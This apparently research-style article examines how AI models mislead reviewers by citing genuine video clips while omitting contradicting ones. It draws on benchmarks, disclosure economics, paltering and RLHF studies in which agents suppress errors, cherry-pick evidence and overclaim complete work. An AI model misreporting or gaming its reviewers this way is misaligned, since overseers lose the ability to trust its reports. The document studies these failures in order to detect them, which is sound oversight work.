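# Selective citation of video clips by AI models, and how a reviewer can detect it

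## Checking a report on a video through the clips it cites

Some AI models can answer questions about a long video, so their users do not have to watch it. Those users must then decide whether to believe an account of something they have not seen. One remedy is to have the model cite the clips that its answer is based on, so that anyone can check them. A model cites selectively when it points to genuine clips that support its claim and omits clips it found that contradict the claim. This defeats the remedy, because every cited clip can be authentic and correctly described while the claim is false.

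The *reporting model* is the AI system that has seen the whole video and makes claims about it. The *reviewer*, a person or another model, must accept or reject those claims without watching the whole video.

A reviewer may not watch the whole video because it takes too long. A person needs two hours to watch a two-hour video at normal speed, and a reviewing model uses computation on every frame it examines. Looking at a few evenly spaced frames takes little computation but tends to miss the seconds that matter. *NexSight* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on 310 questions about long videos. The model answered 37.74% correctly from 64 evenly spaced frames, and 54.52% in its best run when it could search the timeline freely. Given the evidence frames from the answer key, it answered 79.35% correctly. That last run also used a higher reasoning setting, so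 the frames may not account for the whole gain, but knowing where to look evidently helps a good deal.

Some reviewers cannot see video at all. In *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025), two models argue about an image before a "blind" judge, who cannot see the image and relies on their arguments alone. A text-only reviewer of a video must likewise rely on what others write about each clip. A reviewer who can watch some of the video is limited by the *clip budget*, the maximum number of segments they can watch.

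A *segment pointer* is a start and end time that marks the stretch of video a reviewer should open. *Foresee-to-Ground* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes these pointers explicit. It first divides the video into a ranked pool of candidate segments, each with an identifier and a rough time interval. The language model must then cite exactly one identifier before it gives a refined start and end time, so a reader can see which event the model selected. One citation is enough for this system because its task is to find a moment that matches a description, but a claim about how often something happens would need more.

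### A robot arm on film for two hours

Suppose a two-hour recording of a robot arm picking up objects is cut into 720 ten-second segments. The arm makes 60 grasp attempts, and for simplicity each one fits inside a single segment. It succeeds 24 times and fails 36 times, a success rate of 40%. In three segments, the arm enters a forbidden zone.

The reporting model has seen all of this. It reports that nine in ten grasps succeeded and that the arm never entered the zone. If the first claim were true, there would be 54 successes.

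Suppose the reviewer can watch twelve clips, totaling 120 seconds, or about 1.7% of the recording. The model cites twelve. Ten show grasp attempts, nine successful and one failed, which is consistent with the rate it claims. The other two show the arm working well clear of the zone. The reviewer watches all twelve, finds that each matches its description, and accepts a report that is wrong on both points.

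The missing clips are *counter-segments*, stretches of the same video that contradict or weaken the claim. Any one of the three zone entries refutes "never". The claim "nine in ten" allows for six failures, so no single failed grasp refutes it, but the 36 failures together do. If the model had overlooked the zone entries, its report would be a mistake of perception and not selective citation, though the reviewer could not tell the difference from the report.

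The model's claim about the zone is a *universal claim*, which means that something always or never happened. Its claim about grasps is a *frequency claim*, which means that something happened at a certain rate. An *existence claim*, such as "The arm picked up an object," means only that something happened at least once, so one good clip settles it. Xie and colleagues make a similar point about exact counts. To prove a count of three, a model also has to rule out a fourth occurrence that it overlooked and a single occurrence that it counted as two.

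### Supporting clips and representative clips

A reviewer can open a cited clip to check whether it shows what the model reported. But the reviewer can't determine from the clip alone whether it is representative, meaning that the rest of the recording looks like it in the respect that matters.

Opening the cited clips is still useful, because models do attach clips that show nothing relevant. *What You Ask is What You Ground* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined two earlier systems that answer questions about a video and mark the supporting interval. It measured how much the intervals for different questions about the same video overlapped. The average overlap was 85.7% and 88.9% for the two systems, compared with 21.3% in the reference annotations, where low overlap is expected because the questions concern different moments. The systems returned nearly the same stretch of video whatever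 the question was, and a reviewer who opened a few of the clips would soon notice.

With the robot arm, by contrast, a successful grasp looks the same on screen whether the arm succeeds in 24 or 54 of 60 attempts. Unless the twelve cited segments happen to show something like a heap of dropped objects in the background, they carry no information about the other 708, so watching them again or more slowly does not help.

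### How benchmarks grade a pointer

Researchers have begun to test whether video models can back up their answers. Their benchmarks compare the evidence a model cites with a reference set that annotators or other models prepared beforehand. The usual measure of agreement in time is *intersection over union* (IoU), which divides the time shared by the model's interval and the reference interval by the total time the two cover. If the reference runs from second 600 to second 610 and the model cites 604–614, they share 6 seconds and cover 14, so the IoU is 0.43. A related measure, intersection over prediction, divides the shared time by the length of the model's interval, which gives 0.6 in this example.

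Models do worse on such measures than their answers would suggest. *Evidence-Backed Video Question Answering* (Wang, Zhou et al., 2026) found that Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro chose the right answer 83.7% of the time on clips that mostly lasted no more than a few minutes, but its intervals had an average IoU of 42.8%. *VideoZeroBench* (Meng, Tan et al., 2026) used harder questions on videos averaging eleven minutes, and counted an interval as accurate when its IoU exceeded 0.3. The best model, Gemini-3.7-Flash, answered 24.8% of the questions correctly and gave both a correct answer and an accurate interval for 14.2%. People who tried a subset of 50 questions scored 67.6% and 63.5% on the same two measures. However, the models gave their intervals in reply to a separate prompt, so a bad interval there does not prove that the answer came from the wrong part of the video.

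Overlap in time leaves open whether the model understood what happens in the interval. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EG-VQA*, therefore require a short description with each interval and grade the two together. Their benchmark has 11,838 questions on 2,067 videos, which last about three minutes on average, and each question comes with 2.27 reference segments on average. The measure, *EG-F1*, works as follows:

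1. For every pair of a cited segment and a reference segment, compute the IoU of the intervals and the similarity in meaning of the descriptions. A language model turns each description into a vector, and the cosine of the angle between the vectors serves as the similarity.
2. Discard every pair that falls below a threshold on either measure.
3. Match the remaining segments one to one, in the way that gives the highest total of IoU times similarity. Call the number of matches $M$.
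4. Divide $M$ by the number of cited segments to get the precision $P$, and by the number of reference segments to get the recall $R$. Then $\text{EG-F1} = 2PR/(P+R)$.

The one-to-one rule stops a model from earning credit more than once for the same event. The published figures are averages of the score over three pairs of thresholds, ranging from an IoU of 0.3 and a similarity of 0.5 to an IoU of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.75. The accuracy column below gives half credit for partly correct answers, and the middle column applies the same F1 formula to time alone.

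| | Answer accuracy (%) | Time only, IoU ≥ 0.3 | EG-F1, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.24 | 17.85 | 3.33 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 45.95 | 41.88 | 10.56 |
| EG-Reasoner | 42.71 | 48.02 | 12.28 |
| Humans (200 questions) | 70.95 | 89.48 | 56.34 |

GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Luna give correct answers about equally often, but GPT-5.6 Luna, the newer model, scores three times as high on evidence. EG-Reasoner, which Huang and colleagues trained for this task, answers slightly less accurately than either but cites better evidence. A correct answer is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the evidence cited. The very low values in the last column need some care because the similarity threshold penalizes differences in wording. With the IoU threshold fixed at 0.3, raising the similarity threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 lowers human scores from 84.61 to 47.67. However, the gap between models and people is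 also wide when only timing is scored.

Training on answers does little to close this gap. When Huang and colleagues trained a small open model with rewards only for correct answers and proper format, its accuracy rose from 27.96% to 36.17%, but its EG-F1 rose only from 3.33 to 4.21. EG-Reasoner is the same base model trained with an added reward for matching the reference evidence.

### Why these scores miss an omission

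The reference set in EG-VQA consists of segments that support the reference answer. Similarly, *Video-DCI* (2026), a benchmark for questions that require several videos, defines an acceptable set of clips as one that suffices for the reference answer. Neither reference set has a separate category for clips that count against a claim.

In the robot arm example, the question is how the arm picks up an object, and the reference evidence is four successful grasps. Under EG-F1, a model that cites those four and describes them well scores a perfect 1. If a second model cites the same four plus four failed grasps, its recall is still 1, but its precision drops to one half and its score to 0.67. EG-F1 counts the failures as noise because they have no match in the reference set.

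If the question were instead about the success rate, all 60 attempts would be reference evidence, and omissions would lower the score. But the score would reflect only how many attempts were missing, not which ones. The reporting model's ten grasp pointers, nine successes and one failure, have a precision of 1 and a recall of one sixth, for an EG-F1 of 0.29. A fair selection of four successes and six failures would also score 0.29, as would ten failures.

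Counting benchmarks come closest to a complete reference set. *TRACE* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) introduces one that lists every occurrence of the event as evidence for a counting question and checks whether the model looked at each one. The paper's own system answered 63.5% of the questions correctly, but the figure falls to 50.7% when a correct answer counts only if the system examined at least two frames from every required interval. This check catches a model that guessed from a partial view. The reporting model in the example would pass the viewing part of the check, because it looked at all 60 attempts and all three zone entries. The check would not detect what that model kept from the reviewer, because it covers only the frames a model examined before answering.

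Claims about a whole recording are also hard to use in a benchmark, and some designs exclude them. Wang and colleagues filtered out questions whose evidence spans the entire video, which would exclude a claim like "the arm never entered the zone" if it were true. Xie and colleagues keep counts and similar claims, but before accepting such a question, they search the wider video for counterexamples to the draft answer to make sure their answer key is right. When they grade a model, they check its answer and whether the frames it viewed fall within the reference intervals.

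All of these benchmarks would still mark the robot-arm report as wrong, since the answer key gives a success rate of 40% and three zone entries. A reviewer outside a benchmark has no answer key and must rely on what one or more models select.

In *consultancy*, a single model tries to convince a judge of the answer it has to defend, and under the rules in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) it may not concede. In *debate*, two models argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, who decides between them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that debate raised the accuracy of non-expert human judges on scientific and technological topics from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not improve it. Weaker language models acting as judges showed no comparable gain from debate in most settings.

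The robot-arm report with its twelve pointers is a case of consultancy, because everything the reviewer knows about the recording comes from the model whose claims the reviewer is checking. Debate would add an *opponent model*, which also has access to the full video and is rewarded for showing that the report is wrong. Here it could do so with one pointer to any of the three segments where the arm enters the zone.

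## How genuine clips can support a false conclusion

How much a genuine clip proves depends on the logical form of the claim and, for some claims, on who picked the clip. For example, one clip can refute the claim that something never happens in a two-hour recording, but twelve clips can't prove that claim, because it could happen in the parts they leave out.

### At least once, always and never

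One clip is enough to show that something happened at least once, even if the model searched all 720 segments for its best example. But a clip of a successful grasp does not show that the arm can grasp reliably, because a lucky grasp would look the same.

Several clips can prove a minimum count in the same way. Clips of nine different successful grasps prove that the arm succeeded at least nine times, even if the model chose them selectively.

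Favorable clips cannot prove a universal claim unless they cover the whole recording. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, give a simple mathematical version of this, in which the world is a list of features and a debater can only reveal a feature's true value. One of their questions has the answer "yes" only if each of the first $K$ features equals 1. When the true answer is "yes", an honest debater has to reveal all $K$ features to prove it, while a debater arguing for "no" only has to avoid revealing any of them.

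For the robot arm, let a feature equal 1 when the arm stays out of the forbidden zone for an entire segment. Then $K$ is 720, but the reviewer can watch only twelve segments. Even if the arm had stayed out of the zone throughout, the model could not prove it with twelve segments.

The claim is false in the actual recording, but the arm stays out of the zone in 717 segments, so the model could cite 119.5 minutes of footage without showing an entry. A reviewer who watched all of it would have seen 99.6% of the recording and would still have no proof of the claim.

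A clip can partly support a claim of "never" if it shows why the event could not happen, for example because a steel guard is bolted across the zone. But the claim then depends on the guard staying in place for the full two hours, which is another universal claim.

### What five successful grasps prove about a rate

Suppose the reviewer thinks the arm's success rate is equally likely to be 90% or 40%, then watches five grasps, all of which succeed. The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly this favors one rate over the other. It is the probability of seeing those five successes if the rate is 90%, divided by the probability of seeing them if the rate is 40%.

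If the reviewer drew the five attempts at random, the ratio is

$$\frac{0.9^5}{0.4^5} = \left(\frac{0.9}{0.4}\right)^5 \approx 58.$$

Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives the new odds. Even odds become 58 to 1, so the reviewer should now be about 98% confident in the higher rate. (The formula treats the draws as independent. For five different attempts out of the 60 in the recording, the ratio is about 74.)

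Now suppose the model picked the five clips because they show successes. It has 54 successes to pick from if the success rate is 90%, and 24 if the rate is 40%. It can find five either way, so the probability of seeing five successes is 1 in both cases. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the reviewer should stay at 50%, even if these are the same five clips that were strong evidence when the reviewer drew them at random.

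A reviewer often won't know which of these situations applies. Let $s$ be the reviewer's probability that the model picked only successes, and assume that it otherwise drew the clips at random. If $s$ is the same whatever the true rate, the likelihood ratio becomes

$$\frac{s + (1-s)\,0.9^5}{s + (1-s)\,0.4^5}.$$

| Probability that the model picked only successes | Likelihood ratio | Confidence in the 90% rate, from even odds |
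|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58 | 98% |
| 1% | 30 | 97% |
| 10% | 5.8 | 85% |
| 50% | 1.6 | 61% |
| 100% | 1 | 50% |

If a reviewer suspects a one-in-ten chance that the model selected the clips, the ratio loses nine tenths of its value. Showing more successes does not restore it, and with twelve successes out of twelve it falls to 3.5. Even if an arm succeeds 90% of the time, twelve randomly drawn clips would all show successes only 28% of the time, so a perfect run makes it more likely that the model picked the clips.

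Five clips that all show successes can even be slight evidence against a high success rate. This happens if a model shows random attempts when the rate is 90% but picks successes when it is 40%. The probability of seeing five successes is then 0.59 at the 90% rate and 1 at the 40% rate, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.59 for the higher rate.

This may be why a careful deceiver would include a failure, as the robot-arm report does. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2022) calls this an imitation strategy. In Gao's model, a sender with a large set of genuine data wants a receiver to think well of the situation the data describe. The sender does best by dropping observations until the rest resemble what a better situation would naturally produce. The robot-arm recording contains 24 successes, enough for about 26 clips at a ratio of nine successes to one failure, which is more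 than twice as many clips as the reviewer can watch.

A reviewer who treated the ten grasp clips as a representative sample would wrongly favor a 90% success rate over a 40% one. Each success multiplies the odds in favor of 90% by 2.25, and each failure divides them by 6, because the probability of failure is 0.1 at the 90% rate and 0.6 at the 40% rate. Nine successes and one failure give odds of about 246 to 1 for the 90% rate. The same calculation over all 60 attempts gives odds of more than $10^{19}$ to 1 for the 40% rate.

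Kovařík and Carey's judge updates at face value, treating the revealed features as if nobody had selected them. When the features are independent evidence, their weights add up on a logarithmic scale. The arithmetic is correct for each feature, but the total depends on which features the judge is shown.

A reviewer who assumes the worst about how the clips were selected can conclude only that there were at least as many successes and failures as the clips show. Nine successes and one failure among 60 attempts prove that the success rate is between 15% and 98%. If the model used all twelve clips to show successes, it could raise the lower bound to 20%. It would need 54 clips of successes to prove the rate it claims, and the reviewer would also have to know that there were only 60 attempts.

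### Order and cause

Reports on a recording often do more than count events, such as claiming that one event came before another or caused it. Because these claims are about how the clips relate, a reviewer can confirm every clip and still accept an order or a cause that none of them shows.

Suppose the arm made 30 attempts in each hour of the session and succeeded in 12 of them both times, but the report also claimed that the arm improved. The model cites six failures from the first hour and six successes from the second, each with its correct time. A reviewer who watches these clips in order will think the arm learned to grasp.

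Correct timestamps help against a cruder trick, presenting clips out of order, because the reviewer can use them to restore the sequence. But the timestamps don't show what happened between the clips.

Film editors have long relied on viewers to fill such gaps. In the *Kuleshov effect*, viewers attribute different emotions to the same neutral face depending on the images around it. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to social media posts in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*. They arrange truthful fragments to lead language models to infer a connection that no fragment establishes, and the models they tested often inferred it.

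One case from Hu and colleagues concerns the 2015 attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. The posts mentioned a police officer, Ahmed Merabet, early on and later reported his death. The model concluded from his early appearance that he was the first victim. In another case, about a siege in a Sydney café, a count of 13 people appeared among reports about hostages, and the model took it for the number of hostages. Hu and colleagues worked with text, but a set of video clips also leaves a reviewer to infer how the events are connected.

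Where a clip starts and ends can also mislead. A clip might end after the arm lifts an object but just before the object falls. The fixed ten-second segments in the example prevent this, because each attempt fits inside one segment and the reviewer sees all of it. Some systems, such as the one Zheng and colleagues describe, let the model choose more freely where a clip starts and ends. A reviewer can guard against a misleading cut by watching five extra seconds on either side of each clip, but then a budget of 120 seconds covers six clips instead of twelve.

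A causal claim needs a comparison. Suppose the model attributes failed grasps to glare from a window. Of the 30 attempts with glare, 18 fail, but so do 18 of the 30 without it, so glare appears to make no difference. The model can still fill its whole clip budget from the 18 attempts that show both glare and failure. To test the claim, the reviewer would need the failure rates with and without glare. Those are two frequency claims, and chosen clips are weak evidence for both. Even a real difference between the rates would not establish that glare was the cause, since the objects might have been harder to grasp at the time of day when the sun came in.

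### Treating silence as bad news

So far the reviewer has asked only what the cited clips prove. A reviewer who knows that the model chose them can also ask why it left out others. Economists have studied this question for sellers who know more about a product than their customers do, and their answer is encouraging under certain conditions.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from a box's size that it holds at most 100 apples. The seller knows the exact number and cannot lie about it, but may be vague or say nothing. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven and charged more. If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is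 empty.

This is often called the *unraveling* argument. A seller with a full box has a reason to say so. Buyers then expect fewer apples in an unlabeled box, which gives a seller with 99 apples a reason to disclose the number, and so on down to the empty box. Silence therefore gains the seller nothing, even with no competitor to expose the truth.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who has $N$ pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them but not misreport them. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy, the salesman withholds nothing that matters to the buyer's decision. The proof is short:

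1. The salesman can always reveal everything. If he chooses to withhold something, the buyer must value the product at least as highly as full disclosure would have led them to.
2. A rational buyer who understands the salesman's strategy values products correctly on average.
3. If withholding raised the valuation of some products and lowered it for none, the average would be too high. So withholding cannot raise the valuation of any product.

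The buyer enforces this through what Milgrom calls extreme skepticism, which means assuming that any missing information is as unfavorable as it could be.

Under the same rule, the reviewer in the robot arm case would count every attempt the model omits as a failure and every missing segment as a possible zone entry. The model would then have reason to show all of a good recording, and hiding the worst parts of a bad one would not help it. If the rule worked here, the reviewer would need neither an opponent model nor random checks.

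### Why the disclosure argument breaks down for video

The clip budget is the most obvious obstacle. Grossman limits his result to facts that a seller can communicate and a buyer can verify at negligible cost. His counterexample is a doctor's contribution to the study of ulcers, which a patient might need four years of medical training to appreciate. A reviewer can easily understand the claim "The arm never entered the zone", but must watch two hours of video to verify it.

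A reviewer who applied extreme skepticism anyway would reject the false report, but would also reject true ones. If the arm succeeded in 54 of 60 attempts, the model could still show only twelve of those successes. The reviewer would count the other 48 attempts as failures and calculate a success rate of 20%, the same as for the recording with 24 successes. Because at least 708 segments always remain unseen, no model could convince this reviewer that the arm stayed out of the zone.

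Milgrom also analyzes a buyer who can take in only $k$ of the $N$ pieces of data. He shows that in one equilibrium, the salesman reports the $k$ most favorable pieces. The buyer expects this and assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported.

How much the reviewer learns depends on the kind of data. If each grasp had a quality score from 0 to 100, and the twelfth-best grasp scored only 55, the reviewer would know that at least 48 of the 60 grasps scored 55 or less. If each grasp is marked only as a success or a failure, every recording with at least twelve successes produces the same set of clips, so the reviewer can rule out only success rates below 20%. The limit also gives a dishonest model an excuse for leaving out most of the recording, since an honest model would have to do the same.

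The reviewer may also not know what evidence exists. Milgrom notes that his main result in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggests that a more realistic model would make $N$ uncertain and impossible to verify, but does not develop one. In the robot-arm case, the reviewer sees ten grasps and cannot tell whether the arm made ten attempts or 60. If it made only ten, the report would be complete and its nine-in-ten claim would be true.

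Unlike Milgrom's buyer, a reviewer of video knows the length of the recording and can work out that the model left out 708 of the 720 segments. But the reviewer has no list of which segments contain a grasp attempt, so the 50 missing attempts are hard to distinguish from the hundreds of omitted segments in which the arm may be doing nothing of interest.

Gao's results suggest that skepticism alone does not solve this problem. Even when the receiver expects selective disclosure, senders with a lot of data and a poor situation do better than they would if the receiver could see everything. Senders with little data, or with a favorable situation, disclose all their data and are still doubted. An honest model with a good recording is therefore trusted less because other models report selectively.

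A model may also omit evidence innocently, because it never found the clip. In Grossman's example, buyers know that the seller knows how many apples are in the box, but a reviewer doesn't know whether a video model found the missing clip.

The effect on the inference is easy to calculate. Suppose the reviewer asks to see the arm's 31st attempt and considers success and failure equally likely. The model shows the clip only if it can find the attempt and the grasp succeeded. Let $d$ be the probability that it can find the attempt. If the model shows nothing, the probability that the grasp failed is

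$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5\,(1-d)} = \frac{1}{2-d}.$$

When $d$ is 1, silence proves failure. When $d$ is 0.7, the probability of failure is 77%, and when $d$ is 0.2, it is 56%, barely above the starting point. Silence from a weak searcher is therefore only slight evidence of failure, so a model that hides failures benefits if the reviewer thinks it is bad at finding things. That is believable at present, because even the best model on VideoZeroBench rarely backed a correct answer with an accurate interval.

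Grossman's second proposal is for cases in which buyers can't easily verify quality. The seller can offer a warranty against a problem that buyers can observe later, such as a car breaking down. Buyers should then suspect any seller who offers less than full cover. The equivalent for a reporting model would be a penalty whenever someone later discovers a counter-segment that the report left out. This avoids the problem of showing everything in advance, but it only works if somebody looks later. It would also punish honest oversights, because the reviewer usually can't distinguish them from deliberate omissions.

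### Misleading with true statements

Outside economics, the usual name for this kind of deception is *paltering*. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines it as "the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression," and distinguishes it from lying by commission, which uses false statements, and lying by omission, which is a passive failure to correct or disclose something. Selective citation fits the definition of paltering better than that of omission, because the model actively shows the reviewer successes while leaving out the failures.

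Schauer and Zeckhauser (2009) include selective reporting among their examples in *Paltering*. One of the two plays tournament bridge. Asked about his successes, he might mention that he recently reached the finals of the World Pairs Championship but leave out that 10% of the pairs reach the finals and that he more often does worse. The listener hears a true claim that something happened and infers from it how often it happens.

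The robot-arm report combines paltering with plain falsehood, since "nine in ten" and "never" are false. The model could remove both claims, present the same clips under the heading "Grasps from the session", and let the reviewer infer a success rate. Nothing in that report would be false, and a counter-segment would have no stated claim to contradict. It therefore helps if the reviewer has the model state its conclusion, with a number or a "never" that evidence can refute.

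Direct questions help in a similar way. Rogers and colleagues describe an earlier negotiation experiment by Schweitzer and Croson, in which participants sold a computer with a faulty hard drive. Buyers who did not ask directly never learned about the fault. Sellers were far more likely to reveal it when asked directly, although some lied.

A direct question can still draw a true but evasive answer. In one experiment by Rogers and colleagues, 550 people imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start in the past year. A buyer asked whether the car had ever had problems. The misleading true answer was that it drove very smoothly and had started last week at −5 degrees Fahrenheit. Similarly, a model could answer "Did the arm ever enter the zone?" with two clips of the robot arm working well clear of it. The reviewer should notice that the reply contains neither a yes nor a no.

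The experiment also measured how willing people were to mislead in this way. In half of the design, participants chose between the truth and the evasive answer, and in the other half, between the truth and an outright lie. The truth gave them a 30% chance of a one-dollar bonus, the evasive answer 60%, and the lie 80%. Although the lie offered the best odds, only 55% of those who could lie did, while 71% of those who could give the evasive answer did. Participants also rated the evasive answer as more ethical than the lie, by 4.05 to 2.12 on a seven-point scale.

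That moral preference need not carry over to an AI model. Schauer and Zeckhauser give another reason for paltering, which does not depend on conscience. Someone can identify and punish the false statement in a lie, but a palterer can claim that the listener misunderstood. They conjecture that paltering does more total harm than lying because it is safer for the deceiver and so more common. They have no tally to support this, but the incentive they describe applies wherever a check penalizes false statements and ignores misleading selections of true ones.

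## Why a model would leave out contradicting clips

A model can learn to cite selectively without anyone intending it, if its training rewards reports that reviewers approve. In a common training method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's outputs, and training makes the model produce more of the kinds they prefer. Usually a second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict people's judgments, and its predictions are used in place of theirs.

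### Approval as the reward

Suppose the reporting model claims that nine in ten grasps succeed. In half of its training runs, it cites nine successes and one failure, and in the other half it cites ten random attempts, typically four successes and six failures. Reviewers approve the report 90% of the time when they see the nine successes and 5% of the time when they see the random attempts. Training makes outputs with above-average reward more likely, so the model learns to cite the nine successes.

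Reviewers who cannot see the rest of the recording approve equally often whether or not the claim is true, so the model learns the same lesson either way. If the arm really did succeed nine times in ten, that lesson would be harmless, because the clips that win approval would also be representative.

This explains the choice of clips, but not why the model makes a false claim. An honest report of a 40% success rate, with four successes and six failures, could look just as convincing, so something else must favor the false claim. Reviewers may prefer good news, or the model may be unable to work out the right answer, so the best it can do is defend a wrong one persuasively.

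### When the reviewer sees only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this argument. In its setting, the model sees a full sequence of states $\vec{s}$, but the human rater sees only observations $\vec{o}$. For the robot arm, $\vec{s}$ would be the whole recording and the model's report, and $\vec{o}$ would be the report and the twelve clips.

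Let $G(\vec{s})$ be the true value of what happened. The human cannot see it, so they form a belief $B(\vec{s}'\mid\vec{o})$ about which sequences could lie behind the observations, and judge by the average value under that belief:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) = \sum_{\vec{s}'} B(\vec{s}'\mid\vec{o})\,G(\vec{s}').$$

Lang and colleagues assume that the human is more likely to prefer one output to another the more its $G_{\text{obs}}$ exceeds the other's. They show that standard RLHF, given unlimited comparisons, then favors the behavior with the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$, the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$. $J$ is the true average, calculated from $G$. The difference between $G_{\text{obs}}$ and $G$ is an overestimation error when $G_{\text{obs}}$ is higher and an underestimation error when it is lower.

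They then define two failures, each relative to some reference behavior:

- *Deceptive inflation* means that the human overestimates the model more on average, and $J_{\text{obs}}$ is higher.
- *Overjustification* means that the human underestimates the model less on average, but $J$ is lower. The model pays a real cost to make a good impression.

Suppose a session earns one point per successful grasp and loses five points per zone entry and one point per minute the reviewer spends watching clips. The actual session had 24 successes and three entries, and the reviewer watched two minutes of clips, so its true value is 7. Now suppose a better session had 54 successes and no entries, but a skeptical reviewer accepted only 40 of the successes after watching twelve clips.

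| Session and clips | True value | Value as the reviewer judges it |
|---|---|---|
| Actual session, twelve representative clips | 7 | 7 |
| Actual session, twelve selected clips | 7 | 52 |
| Better session, twelve clips | 52 | 38 |
| Better session, all 60 attempts | 44 | 44 |

In the actual session, training favors showing the selected clips, which is deceptive inflation. In the better session, training favors showing all 60 attempts, because 44 looks better than 38. This is overjustification, since the reviewer loses eight minutes on a session that was good anyway.

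The main theorem applies when what happened fully determines what the reviewer sees. It compares a behavior that the reviewer rates highest, but that is not truly best, with a truly best behavior that the reviewer rates lower. A behavior's value by the reviewer's ratings, $J_{\text{obs}}$, equals its true value, $J$, plus the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. The top-rated behavior has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the truly best one, so it must have more overestimation (deceptive inflation), less underestimation (overjustification), or both.

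Lang and colleagues also trained simple simulated agents to install software for a human who sees only a log. When the human rarely suspected hidden errors, the agent learned to suppress error messages. In a second task, where a quiet log usually meant success, the agent learned to produce long, unwanted logs when the human distrusted quiet ones. So greater suspicion can replace hidden errors with needless logging. A further mathematical example shows an incentive to hide bad luck. This matters here because a model reporting on the arm could gain from hiding the arm's failures even if it does not control the arm.

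The problem disappears if the human knows exactly how the model behaves and reasons perfectly about it, much as in the economists' disclosure argument. A less demanding remedy is to give the training algorithm a model of the human's beliefs, but that model must be accurate. In three of four small test cases, this remedy produced the behavior that was actually best where standard RLHF did not, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck. None of this shows how far real training moves a model toward the behavior the theory predicts.

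### Early evidence from text

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to search the web, quote passages and answer questions from them. Labelers compared pairs of answers, each shown with its references, because it is easier to judge whether sources support a claim than whether the claim is true. The best system wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one that a reward model ranked highest, so an answer could win partly because its references looked more convincing.

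Nakano and colleagues warned that this procedure gives models an incentive to cherry-pick references that labelers will find convincing, even if those references do not reflect the evidence fairly. They saw early signs of this in the system's tendency to accept assumptions built into a question, but did not measure how often the system left out contrary sources. They suggested debate as a possible remedy.

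*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder to catch. A small model, Llama-2-7B, answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, who could consult the passage, had three minutes to decide which option was correct. They judged answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

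Training barely changed the model's accuracy, but evaluators made more errors afterward. Their error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% with a reward model built for the task, and from 40.8% to 48.2% with one trained on general human preferences. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the task-specific reward model, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the general one.

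Wen and colleagues found that the arguments for wrong answers included fabricated evidence and real passages that the model had cherry-picked from the text. Even evaluators who checked the passages against the source had trouble with them. But this finding was qualitative. The study did not count cherry-picked passages before and after training, so the rise in errors does not measure selective citation.

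The experiment also had serious faults. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that its code cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model did not receive the passage at all. When they reran the experiment with a newer model, full passages and some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. They reran only the version with the general reward model and did not repeat the human study.

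These faults make the experiment a poor guide to ordinary RLHF, but one of them resembles the problem with video. A reward model that reads an argument without the passage is much like a text-only reviewer who reads a report without the recording. However, a reporting model has seen the recording, while Wen's model often lacked the text it needed to answer correctly. Even with the shortened passages restored, along with a reward model that could not read them, the newer model did not trade accuracy for reward, although it learned little.

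### Newer measurements of misleading reports

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated shop in which an assistant is given the features of three products and the customer sees only their prices. It compared each of two small Llama models before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction.

When the product lacked the feature the customer wanted, the share of Llama-3-8b's answers claiming the product had it rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. When the model had no information about the feature, the share rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. Paltering rose by 57.8%. It also became the most harmful of the four kinds of misleading language in the study, as its estimated harm to customers rose from 0.49 to 0.89 on the study's scale of benefit. On two other benchmarks, paltering rose by 7.9% and 4.1%.

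A language model did the labeling, and its judgments matched the majority view of human raters 70–90% of the time. But the raters agreed little with one another, so the paltering figures are less certain than the rates of plainly false claims.

Recent studies of AI agents find that their reports often omit problems:

- *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59–96% of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap.
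- *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) examined 30 successful software repairs. Questions about the state of the task were 34.8 percentage points easier to answer correctly from the full record of the work than from the user's instructions and the agent's reports.
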